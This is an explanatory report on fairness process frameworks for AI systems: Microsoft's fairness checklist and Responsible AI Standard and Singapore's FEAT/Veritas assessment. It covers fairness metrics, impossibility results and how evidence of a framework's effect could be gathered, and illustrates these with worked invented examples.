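# Process frameworks and guidelines for building fair AI software: their steps, their use and the evidence that they work

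## What a fairness process is and how it can be tested

A fairness process framework is a written sequence of steps, questions or documents that a software team uses to make fairness part of building and running an AI system. Microsoft, Singapore's financial regulator, the engineers' association IEEE, the University of Chicago's business school and the city of Amsterdam have each published one. These systems mostly make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a benefits claim needs a closer look, or how ill a patient is. Fairness here concerns whether the system treats one demographic group worse than another. A demographic group is a set of people who share a characteristic such as sex, age, ethnicity or nationality.

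### How a system comes to treat groups differently

Most of these systems learn from records. Developers gather past cases, each with some facts about a person and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. An algorithm then finds patterns that link the facts to the label. *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (Weerts, 2021) explains that deleting sex or ethnicity from the records rarely makes the model fair. A postcode can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for ethnicity, and several weak proxies together can reveal a person's group quite accurately. Amazon once trained a model to screen CVs without giving it the applicants' gender, and the model still penalised CVs that contained the word "women's".

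The usual diagnosis of "biased data" is too coarse to act on. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine two engineers. One builds a smile detector and finds that it misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves on them. Her colleague has a model that seldom rates women as suitable for a job. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes. The smile detector had lacked examples of women, while the hiring model used a human assessor's rating as its label, which was only a proxy for real ability. If assessors underrate women, more ratings repeat the same error. Both engineers found the gap through disaggregated evaluation (measuring performance separately for each group), but that measurement could not reveal the cause.

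To find the cause, a team has to go back through its decisions. The first is whether to build anything at all. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, sorted about 300 research papers by stage of development and found very little on that decision. Next, the team has to turn a practical aim into something a model can predict. A tax office choosing whom to audit could have its model predict the amount of misreported tax, or only whether that amount exceeds some limit. Black and colleagues cite work in which this choice alone greatly changed who was picked for an audit.

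Data can also make a system unfair. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection for training image classifiers, came from the United States and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on Indian and Pakistani pictures in categories such as "bridegroom". Delhi's police mapped the city inconsistently while building a system to predict crime, because their licence for the mapping software had expired. Deleting incomplete records instead of filling the gaps with estimates can also noticeably change how a model treats different groups.

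A model can also work poorly for groups about whom there is plenty of data. Levels of HbA1c, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single formula for predicting complications may not be the best one for any group. Many models also only produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also produces more wrong flags, which may be more common in some groups than in others.

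Finally, people act on the output. In November 2026 British police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know that a facial-recognition match was intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story. The inspectors also found that the algorithm wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. An officer can catch such an error before an arrest only by making further enquiries instead of taking the match as proof.

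The stages are deciding whether to build a system and what it should predict, gathering and preparing data, building the model, testing it, putting it to use and monitoring it, and eventually retiring it. *Guidance on AI and data protection*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, follows much the same path from project initiation to decommissioning. The ICO adds that the process is not linear and that teams will probably move back and forth between steps.

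### From principles to written steps

Organisations at first answered these problems with statements of principle. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 initiatives had issued one by 2019. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The list resembles the principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt objects that medicine also has ethics committees, licensing, precedents from difficult cases, and a commitment to put the patient's interests first. AI developers are not licensed and often share no aim with the people their systems affect. Reasonable people also disagree about what fairness means, and a statement that everyone can sign hides this disagreement until a developer has to turn it into a requirement.

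Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) made the same complaint more constructively in *From What to How*. They argued that the debate had dealt with the "what" of ethics and neglected the "how", and they sorted the available tools by stage of development so that a developer could look up what might help at each point.

Black and colleagues have some evidence that teaching developers where unfairness comes from is not enough. One of them gave 37 graduate students, all with earlier training in machine learning, a 45-minute lecture on the stages and the harms that can arise at each. The students then worked in small groups on a field of their choice and wrote down a harm, its likely cause and a remedy. Many struggled. A group working on child welfare blamed a tool's harsher assessments of Black communities on its having only three racial categories, though there is no plausible link between the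 two. Others proposed "more comprehensive data collection" without saying what to collect. No comparison group worked from written guidance, so the exercise shows that the task is difficult but not whether a framework would make it easier.

Professionals can also examine too few stages of a model's development. From 2020 the law firm Relman Colfax examined the lender Upstart's model for racial discrimination, under an agreement with Upstart and the civil-rights organisation NAACP. The firm searched for a less discriminatory model by trying different combinations of input variables. It found one that was somewhat less accurate, but by then Upstart had updated its model. Black and colleagues think that a search across all stages of development might have been quicker, which is reasonable but untested.

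Frameworks occupy the ground between principles and formulas. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, describe principles as too abstract for practitioners to apply directly, and bare mathematical definitions as demanding too much expertise. The forms in between vary a good deal:

- A checklist gives items to do or discuss at set moments, such as before launch.
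- A handbook explains at greater length how to carry out the work, usually with examples.
- An assessment method takes one particular system through fixed questions and measurements and ends in a written judgement.
- A standard states requirements that an organisation can claim to meet and that an outsider can check.
- In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine a system's documents and test results, ideally staff who did not build it.

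These categories overlap, and a handbook may well contain a checklist. All of them are open to the objection in *Ethics as a service* (2021) that many such tools help a team diagnose a problem without prescribing what to do next, which encourages box-ticking.

### Three metrics and a mathematical limit

Teams that follow a framework eventually have to measure fairness. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. A fairness criterion is a chosen metric plus the largest gap the team will accept. The choice of metric can determine whether a system counts as fair, as an invented example shows.

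Suppose a model flags tax returns for audit in two groups of 100 taxpayers each. In group A, 50 returns contain a serious error, and in group B, 20 do, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%. In both groups the model catches 80% of the faulty returns and wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty returns | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Faulty returns flagged | 40 | 16 |
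| Correct returns flagged | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| All flags | 50 | 32 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 50% |

The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the model flags for audit, and it is higher in group A. The false positive rate is the share of correct returns that the model flags, and it is one in five in both groups. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, and it is a half in group B and a fifth in group A. The model therefore favours group B on the first metric, neither group on the second and group A on the third.

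No amount of engineering skill removes this conflict in general. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties the quantities together. With *p* for the base rate, FDR for the false discovery rate and "catch rate" for the share of true cases that the model flags, it reads:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × catch rate

For group A that is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8, also 20%. Now suppose the tax office requires flags to be equally reliable for both groups, so B's false discovery rate must fall to 20% while its catch rate stays the same. B's false positive rate must then be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, which means the model can wrongly flag only 4 of B's 80 correct returns. A correct return from group A is then four times as likely to be flagged as one from group B.

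Chouldechova's result, then, is that when base rates differ and the false discovery rate is the same in both groups, the false positive rate and the catch rate cannot both be equal as well. The exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly. (A model that catches no true cases at all falls outside the equation.)

A dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, prompted this work. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be classed as high-risk. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both claims could be true, because with those rates, equal reliability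 made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions. First, scores must be calibrated within each group, so that among people in either group who score 0.3, 30% are true cases. Second, true cases must have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who are not true cases must also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

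Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases. If a group's base rate is *p*, and its true cases have an average score of *y* and the others *x*, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. Two groups with different values of *p* can share the same *x* and *y* only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem covers scores from human judges as well as from software.

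Neither proof shows which metric a team should prefer or that every gap is inevitable, since a gap may also come from poor data or a bad label. Recorded base rates may also be unreliable. Weerts points out that if fraud analysts scrutinise one group more, they find more fraud there, which raises the recorded base rate regardless of the true rate. A framework whose only instruction is to "check for fairness" therefore leaves out the hard part, choosing a criterion and justifying it.

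### What would count as evidence that a framework works

Four questions apply to every framework. Does anyone use it in real work, and how fully? Can the intended users understand it and carry it out? Do different teams that follow the same steps on the same problem reach the same result? And does the system become fairer?

These are questions of uptake, usability, consistency and effect, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A company can require a checklist that its engineers fill in without thinking. Two teams can find a handbook clear, apply it to the tax example, and disagree because one compared false positive rates and the other compared false discovery rates. They can also reach the same wrong conclusion if neither questioned the label.

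Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, whether a treatment can work under favourable test conditions, from effectiveness, whether it does work in ordinary practice. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* traces the idea to Archibald Cochrane in the early 1970s and to a 1986 paper by Brian Flay, and notes that efficacy is necessary for effectiveness but not sufficient. Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Tempering implementation optimism*, list reasons why the two differ. Trials tend to recruit motivated participants and give them training and close support, while ordinary staff have little time and competing duties. Berman and colleagues applied the distinction to AI tools in a review that found most evaluations focused on usability. An efficacy test of a fairness framework might give volunteers an afternoon to apply it to a prepared dataset.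 An effectiveness test has to follow real projects, with their deadlines and managers, through to the systems they produce.

To show that a framework caused an improvement, a study needs to compare the results with what would have happened without it. Before-and-after comparisons are often misleading because something else may have caused the change. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, includes an American study in which the infection rate after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% after staff began using the checklist. Mortality stayed at about 1%. The staff had also received team training and coaching, so the checklist may not have caused the fall in infections.

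An experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, shows the value of a control group. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 dilemmas from software work. Participants were randomly assigned to first see the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computing, or to read only that their fictional employer had strong ethical standards. One dilemma offered a choice between copying data to a personal drive to work at home and staying late at the office. Of the 29 students who saw the code, 27 chose to stay late, but so did 32 of the 34 others. Without that second group, the code could have appeared effective. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. The result does not carry over directly to fairness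 frameworks, because the study measured questionnaire answers rather than conduct at work, and a code of principles is much vaguer than a list of steps.

Companies can rarely assign frameworks to their teams at random, so researchers can instead compare the change in teams that adopted a framework with the change over the same period in similar teams that did not. If the gap in false positive rates narrowed by six percentage points in the teams that adopted the framework and by five in the others, the framework accounts for at most one point. Even that point is doubtful if the adopters volunteered, because teams that volunteer may already have been working on the problem.

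## Microsoft's AI fairness checklist

The researchers behind Microsoft's AI fairness checklist began with the problem of whether teams would be willing to follow a framework. Until some teams do, no one can compare them with teams that do not. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers developed the checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fifteen were product or program managers and 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The others included designers, software engineers, researchers and consultants. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Microsoft Research, and the fourth was an intern there.

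The researchers started with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes about how people dealt with fairness at work and what they would want from a checklist. The interviewees saw a surgical checklist as an example, but no checklist for AI. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues wrote a first draft. Thirty-eight people then reviewed the checklist in two rounds of 90-minute workshops. In the first round, 19 participants stuck notes on items they wanted to change, add or remove, and coloured dots on those their teams would find easy or difficult. The researchers then revised the draft and drew storyboards of teams using the checklist well or badly. In the second round, 21 people, two of whom had attended the first, commented on the new version and the storyboards.

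All of these people worked on AI systems. No job applicants, patients or benefit claimants took part, so the checklist probably reflects what developers consider workable more than what the people affected by these systems would ask for.

### Lessons from aviation and surgery

Madaio and colleagues involved practitioners because checklists made without them had failed in other fields. Airlines used checklists widely by the 1980s, when investigators linked a series of crashes to their misuse, and the crashes prompted a research programme. Manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks, and so missed critical actions. The researchers advised airlines to fit each list to how their crews worked, let crews adapt it, and set a procedure for carrying it out, such as having the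 co-pilot read out each item and the pilot confirm it.

Surgeons initially refused to use checklists. Later studies found that hospitals did better when they matched checklist items to people's roles and involved staff in the design. Nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns with a checklist in place, and surgeons were more likely to listen. AI teams have a similar hierarchy, in which a junior data scientist may notice a problem that a manager doesn't want to hear about.

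Madaio and colleagues took structural engineering as a closer model for their fairness checklist than aviation, because cockpit checklists mostly remind people of actions that everyone agrees on, and fairness has few of those. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed risks, including some that nobody could have listed in advance. There is little research on whether these checklists work, and most of it relies on simulations. The idea of what the fairness checklist is for therefore comes from a field with little evidence, although Madaio and colleagues took their lessons about adoption from fields with plenty.

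Most earlier AI ethics checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a process for assessing risks. The researchers behind Microsoft's checklist thought such questions made difficult decisions look like simple compliance, so they began their items with verbs such as "define", "scrutinize" and "solicit".

### The six stages, with an invented example

In *AI Fairness Checklist*, Madaio et al. divide a project into six stages and tie each one to meetings that software teams already hold. They call these meetings "pause points", a term from medicine.

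| Stage | Meetings | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Early planning and approval meetings | Describe the system and whom it affects, and consider whether it should exist |
| Define | Specification and design reviews | Settle the design, the datasets and the fairness criteria |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews | Make a trial version, measure it against the criteria and test it with users |
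| Build | Go/no-go discussions, code and release reviews | Repeat the checks on the version for release |
| Launch | Final review before release | Join public benchmarks and prepare for complaints, misuse and withdrawal |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Monitor the system in use and revise it |

The checklist repeats the same steps throughout. The team defines something, such as the system's purpose or a dataset, checks it for harm to particular groups, usually asks outsiders as well, and then revises the definition. If the team cannot remove the harm, it documents why, makes a contingency plan and considers aborting development. After launch, it considers withdrawing the system or shutting it down as a last resort.

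The checklist includes five kinds of harm to look for. A system can allocate opportunities unfairly, work less well for some people, reinforce stereotypes, insult people, or represent a group too much or too little. According to the checklist, completing the items does not guarantee fairness, and teams should add, change or drop items to suit their product.

Suppose a software firm plans a tool that reads CVs and picks a shortlist for call-centre jobs. At the envision stage, the team writes down the tool's purpose, where clients will use it, and what each group of people stands to gain or lose. The team first plans for the tool to reject unsuitable applicants automatically, but notices that clients would get the savings while applicants would be harmed by its errors. It then asks some job-seekers whether they would prefer that the tool did not exist, and they object most strongly to being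 rejected without a person looking at their CV. The team therefore changes the plan so that the tool recommends a shortlist and a recruiter has to read the remaining CVs before turning anyone down. The team also reports to the firm's leaders that the tool will be used for hiring, which is a sensitive use.

At the define stage, the team needs a label. The team has old applications and a record of whom recruiters invited to interview, but the recruiters' choices may reflect prejudice. Two assessors therefore reread the applications with the names removed and judge which applicants were qualified.

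The team also has to choose its fairness criteria, because the checklist contains no metric or limit. It chooses to measure the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist. This share may differ by at most five percentage points between women and men, and between people under 50 and older people. The next item is to look for harms that the criteria would miss. The team has no data on disability, so it plans to test the tool with disabled applicants.

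The first prototype shortlists 80% of qualified men and 65% of qualified women. The team traces the gap to a penalty for career breaks, removes the penalty and measures again:

| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 124 of 160 (78%) | 181 of 240 (75%) | 305 of 400 (76%) |
| 50 and over | 24 of 40 (60%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |
| All ages | 148 of 200 (74%) | 231 of 300 (77%) | 379 of 500 (76%) |

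The tool now meets both criteria, with a gap of three points between the sexes and about two between the age groups, but it finds only 60% of qualified older women. The checklist's preamble includes a warning that a team that considers each group separately can overlook harm to people who belong to two of them. The data include only 40 such women, so part of the shortfall could be chance. The team collects more of their applications, confirms the problem and retrains the model. It records the limits of the data and the model, for instance in a datasheet and a model card, which are short structured summaries. Although the tool meets its criteria, the team then tests it with users and discovers that the software garbles the layout of a blind applicant's CV.

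The build stage repeats these checks because the finished product can differ from the prototype. This tool now also takes in CVs from job websites, and two weeks before the planned release, the gap between women and men is back, at eight points. The team can fix the gap, or it can document why it cannot and consider stopping. The checklist does not specify who makes that decision.

Suppose the firm postpones the release and closes the gap. At the launch stage, the team looks for a public benchmark that lets customers compare the tool with its rivals. It also sets up a way for applicants to complain, a procedure for withdrawing the tool, and a procedure for banning unforeseen uses. If a client wants to use the tool to rank its existing staff for redundancy, the firm can refuse under the last of these.

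At the evolve stage, the team monitors how clients use the tool, any complaints and the fairness criteria, and returns to earlier checklist items as social expectations change. Monitoring these criteria is expensive because assessors have to keep judging fresh samples of CVs. A client's records show whom the tool left off the shortlist, but not which of those people were qualified.

### What practitioners wanted and feared

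Madaio and colleagues found that fairness in most participants' companies depended on a few committed individuals who happened to notice problems. Speaking up carried social risks. One participant described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because the process included no point at which to raise concerns. Another said of the pressure to work quickly, "I get paid to go fast." Junior staff worried about their careers, and some felt that senior colleagues could easily tell them not to speak up.

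Participants hoped that a checklist would turn a personal objection into a routine step. Several wanted something like the "big red button" in software security, which lets a person stop a release without becoming known as a troublemaker. Accessibility, or making products usable by disabled people, offered an encouraging precedent. One participant recalled that teams once would not hold back a release over accessibility problems, but now they do. That change had management support, and many participants thought fairness would need it too.

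They also insisted that the checklist fit their existing work, so the researchers arranged it by stage. Items that called for consulting the people a system affects still looked particularly difficult, because many teams lacked the money or the methods. So did items on tracking fairness after launch, when product teams usually tracked revenue, speed and the number of users but not fairness, even if they had measured it before release. The researchers kept both kinds of item, hoping the items would push companies to change. Consultants had a further problem because they hand a finished system to a customer and may never see how it performs. Participants from start-ups had no formal process for any part of their software development, so they had few established meetings to attach a checklist to.

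Participants mainly feared that the checklist would become a box-ticking exercise. One remembered people who completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed they were safe. Others worried that teams would game numerical targets. But some managers wanted fairness to be among the metrics their own bosses judged them on, because work that doesn't improve those metrics loses out to work that does. These wishes conflict, because a metric helps fairness work compete for staff time but also gives managers something to manipulate. The checklist resolves this by leaving all numbers to the teams, so a team under pressure can choose a generous limit.

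These findings are opinions about a checklist that the participants had not yet used in their work. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists, social media and contacts, which tends to attract people who already care about the subject.

### What happens when teams adapt it

*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked at how practitioners fit the checklist to their own products. The researchers interviewed 13 people from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants described a recent project, then edited the checklist for their own work while thinking aloud. They also sketched how their team had adapted, or would adapt, a checklist like this.

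Only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist. One had used Deon, a data-ethics checklist from the company DrivenData, two had used checklists for sales or system design, and seven had used none. Most of the study therefore concerns what participants expected to happen.

Participants wanted some straightforward adaptations, such as adding rules from their field, like American medical privacy law, and regrouping items by theme. They generally saw this as the product manager's job, with advice from data scientists. One participant suggested adding the fairness items to the existing privacy review, because staff were tired of reviews. Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness could then be treated as merely a part of privacy. Others wanted the items in their project-management software, but such software often suits tasks that a team finishes once, and fairness checks must be repeated.

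Turning a prompt into a task was harder. The prompts are open-ended, which prevents mechanical answers but also leaves people unsure how to begin. One participant loved the item about who gains and who loses power because of a system, but predicted that colleagues would respond, "Well, what do I do about that?"

The most serious problem was authority. One of the three people who had used the checklist, a product manager on health projects, did not know who could decide between "go" and "no-go" after a fairness test. The manager wanted a trained adviser to judge whether a team had completed an item properly. The Deon user, by contrast, feared that a compliance officer would impose the checklist on every project and people would treat it as "busywork". This person thought a checklist helps data scientists force a conversation with decision-makers, but only when the people involved act in good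 faith.

The effect of the instruction to consider aborting therefore depends on how much authority the person following it has. In 2020, practitioners hoped that a checklist would give lone advocates more authority, but the later interviews suggest that it cannot unless the company also names someone to make the decision.

Participants did see a benefit in adapting the list together. The Deon user's team discussed early on whether a model should include race or gender, and could refer back to that discussion whenever the question came up again. One user of Microsoft's checklist valued it as a way "to sensitize people". These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is the participants' own impressions, and three of the study's four authors had helped to make the checklist.

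The six stages suit a team that gathers its own data and trains its own model. Many teams now build on a large model from another company and know little about the data behind it, so they may be unable to carry out the items on datasets. Madaio and colleagues also note that such a team has to work out for itself which items still apply and which are someone else's responsibility, a difficulty that has grown since their study.

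Students at the University of Groningen, working with Statistics Netherlands, produced a pair of checklists in 2020–21. *Fair Algorithms*, by Christopoulos, Bauer and colleagues, takes its five kinds of harm from Microsoft's checklist, but the rest builds on an existing checklist by Statistics Netherlands, Dutch municipalities and other partners. The items are mostly yes-or-no questions, a form that Microsoft's researchers had rejected, although most answers lead to a follow-up. For example, a team that reports unequal representation of groups in its data is advised to collect more data, borrow from another municipality's model, change the project or stop it. This advice is more concrete than Microsoft's "scrutinize", and probably easier for a small municipal team to use. It can also mislead, because representing groups equally in the data does not correct bad labels.

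### The fairness goals in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Teams may adapt the checklist or ignore it. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, by contrast, sets requirements for the company's own products. In a reference guide to the Standard, Microsoft states that many elements of the checklist became requirements in the second version, which Microsoft (2022) made public in June 2022. That version has three fairness goals:

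- F1 concerns quality of service. A team sets the largest acceptable difference in performance between groups and, where appropriate, a minimum for every group.
- F2 covers systems that affect access to finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or welfare. A team sets the largest acceptable difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource or opportunity.
- F3 covers systems that describe or depict people. A team plans and carries out tests for stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group, with no numerical limit.

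Under F1 and F2, a team identifies the groups at risk, including combinations such as older women, and checks whether its data includes them. It then chooses metrics and limits, measures the system and reconsiders the design to reduce gaps between groups. If differences remain, it documents any "justifiable factors" behind them and informs customers. In Microsoft's impact assessment template, teams name and prioritise groups for each goal, and the accompanying guide lists this among the parts that require teamwork.

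The CV tool would fall under F2. Its team would have to compare selection rates, meaning the shares of all women and all men who reach the shortlist, not just the shares of qualified applicants who do. Microsoft narrowed a choice that the checklist leaves open, although each team still sets its own limit.

The Standard also supplies some of the missing authority. Before development starts, named reviewers must approve an impact assessment, which the team updates at least once a year and before each new release stage. The Standard also made it compulsory to keep measuring fairness after release, one of the two tasks that practitioners had found particularly difficult. The other task, consulting members of the affected groups, appears in four stages of the checklist, but in the fairness goals Microsoft only recommends it.

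Those goals also don't include the instruction to consider aborting. A team that fails to meet its limit has to rework the design, explain any remaining gap and tell customers. If a system later stops meeting its limit, the team and the reviewers agree on a plan to close the gap. The Standard does mention discontinuing a system, but that provision is for systems that prove unfit for their purpose.

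When Microsoft (2022) announced the Standard, it said that the document records the approach the company had followed to improve its speech-to-text software. Its staff had learned from that work to involve experts early and to consider how to collect data from communities respectfully. The company expected the fairness goals to help it "get ahead of potential fairness harms".

Microsoft has since widened its focus. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a programme that the company had expanded and equipped with tools to put general norms into practice. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), new guidance in 2024 and 2025 covered systems that remember users, operate computers or act with growing autonomy. The company then rebuilt the Standard with help from more than 80 employees. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026),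 the new version distinguishes models, platforms and applications, and combines core requirements with additional ones for particular situations. This structure may suit teams that build on someone else's model better than the checklist's six stages do.

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products or features. It also handled more than 450 "sensitive uses", a category that includes systems with a major effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities. These figures don't show whether the reviews made the products fairer.

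Fairness remains one of Microsoft's six AI principles, and the company's internal testing platform now includes a benchmark for "fair representation of people". Fairness was less prominent in the report's account of two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, whose developers named violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. They did not list stereotyping, the subject of F3, though they may still have tested for it.

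Neither study of the checklist measured whether systems built with it are fairer. In 2020 the researchers planned pilot studies with teams, but these were meant to gather more feedback. Microsoft is in a better position to find out, because teams that follow its 2022 Standard have to record the gaps between groups before release and at intervals afterwards. The company introduced the Standard gradually, so the teams that came under it later could serve as a comparison group, provided they had also measured their gaps.

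## Singapore's fairness assessment for banks and insurers

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and regulates its banks and insurers. In 2018 it issued 14 principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for financial firms that use AI and data analytics, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. MAS then brought banks, insurers and technology firms together in a consortium called Veritas to turn the principles into an assessment that firms could carry out, starting with fairness.

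### Four principles with room for exceptions

Four of the principles concern fairness:

- AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage any individual or group unless the firm can justify those decisions.
- The firm should justify any personal attributes that it uses as inputs.
- The firm should regularly review its data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to minimise unintentional bias.
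- The firm should regularly review the decisions themselves, so that models behave as it designed and intended.

MAS placed the first two principles under the heading "Justifiability", according to the text reprinted in FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*. They allow a practice if the firm has a good enough reason for it. With such a reason, a lender may refuse one group more often than another or use a customer's age in its model.

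The principles don't define what a good enough reason is. They also don't specify when a group is "systematically disadvantaged", what data is relevant, or which fairness metric to use, as McCalman (2021) points out in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*. McCalman writes as an insider, since he works at Gradient Institute, a non-profit that helped to write the assessment method.

### The five parts of the assessment, with an invented lender

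Gradient Institute spent 2020 developing the first version with the AI firm Element AI, the insurer IAG's Firemark Labs, the consultancy EY and the banks HSBC and UOB. They produced 18 questions, with extensive guidance, for the people who design, develop and run a system to answer. An independent assessor then uses their answers to judge how well the system fits the fairness principles.

*Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (Li, 2021), a set of slides by a MAS official, divides the method into five parts, A to E, and sets out the order of work. The firm defines the scope of the assessment, adapts the questions to the system and gathers information. It then chooses and justifies its metrics before completing the analysis, which makes it harder to pick a metric that makes the system look fair after seeing the results. The analysis ends in a self-assessment report with feedback from "internal stakeholders",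 so the independent assessor may well be a colleague from another department, which is a weaker check than certification by an outside body.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on small personal loans. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Part A covers the system's objectives and context. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. The team works out whom the model can harm or benefit and derives its metrics from that, rather than starting from a list of metrics. Reliable applicants who are refused miss out on a loan they could have repaid, and applicants who get a loan they can't repay end up in debt with a damaged credit record. The team suspects that people under 30 are most at risk of a wrongful refusal. Its fairness criterion is therefore that, among applicants who would repay, the approval rates for people under 30 and people aged 30 and over may differ by at most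 ten percentage points.

In Part B, the team examines its data and model for unintended bias. The bank's records show who repaid, but only among people it approved. It refused many young applicants in the past and doesn't know whether they would have repaid. To find out, the bank approves 1,000 applicants regardless of their scores. Of these, 320 of the 400 applicants under 30 repay, as do 540 of the 600 older applicants. The 140 defaults are expensive, but the bank now has repayment records that its earlier refusals did not distort.

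In Part C, the team measures disadvantage. It checks which of the 1,000 the current model would have approved, and compares that model with a version that does not use age. A repaid loan earns the bank $200 and a default costs it $2,000.

| | Model with age | Model without age |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants approved, under 30 | 224 of 320 (70%) | 256 of 320 (80%) |
| Reliable applicants approved, 30 and over | 486 of 540 (90%) | 480 of 540 (89%) |
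| Gap | 20 points | 9 points |
| Defaults, under 30 | 16 | 22 |
| Defaults, 30 and over | 18 | 18 |
| Profit | $74,000 | $67,200 |

The current model fails the bank's criterion and the version without age meets it, at the price of about 9% of the profit.

In Part D, the bank has to justify its use of personal attributes. It could argue that age belongs in the model because applicants under 30 default twice as often as older ones. The assessor must then decide whether $6,800 justifies turning away 32 more young people who would have repaid. Dropping age does not fully close the gap, probably because other inputs, such as length of credit history, act as proxies for age.

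The version without age also leads to six more defaults among people under 30, who were harmed by being approved. The bank's criterion misses this harm because it counts only applicants who would repay. McCalman calls the trade-off between such harms and benefits an unsolved problem. He adds that most standard metrics treat every harm of one kind as equally large, although a cancelled credit card may hurt someone short of money far more than a wealthy customer.

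Part E covers monitoring. Once the new version is in use, the bank again sees repayments only from people it approved, so it can't simply recalculate the gap each month. It could keep approving a small random sample of applicants, or it could watch approval rates by age for sudden changes. The second option is cheaper but less informative.

A real bank would compare more than two versions. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) shows how to do this, though it is not a test of the Veritas method. The study applied a range of techniques for narrowing gaps between groups to seven real credit-scoring datasets. It recorded each resulting model's profitability and its performance on several fairness criteria, including ones the technique did not target. A bank that did the same would at least know how each option affected profit and fairness before defending one to an assessor.

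### A published case: marketing a loan

For the consortium's first two case studies, UOB and Element AI took credit scoring, and HSBC, Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute took marketing, according to Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics*.

The marketing team decided that if marketing causes someone to take a product, the marketing system bears some responsibility for what the product does to them. This is a broader view of harm than one that counts only leaving people out, under which fairness means showing offers to every group equally often. McCalman compares this to a system that encourages people to start smoking, which an assessor should judge with the effects of smoking in mind.

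The team applied this idea to an artificial system that marketed a personal loan. One of its measures was how far the marketing raised the rate of default, compared with "walk-in" customers who had asked for a loan unprompted. It calculated this overall and for groups at particular risk. McCalman gives no figures, but an invented example shows why both calculations are necessary. Suppose 4% of walk-in borrowers default, and 6% of those who borrowed after a marketing call, but among customers on low incomes the rates are 5% and 12%. The overall increase of two points would hide an increase of seven points for low-income customers. A model that selects the people most likely to accept a loan may be selecting people who are desperate for money, and a metric based on who receives the offer would count this as favourable treatment.

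However, walk-in customers are an imperfect control group because they may differ from people who need persuading. For instance, they may have a specific use for the money. A better control group would be similar customers whom the bank had randomly chosen not to call.

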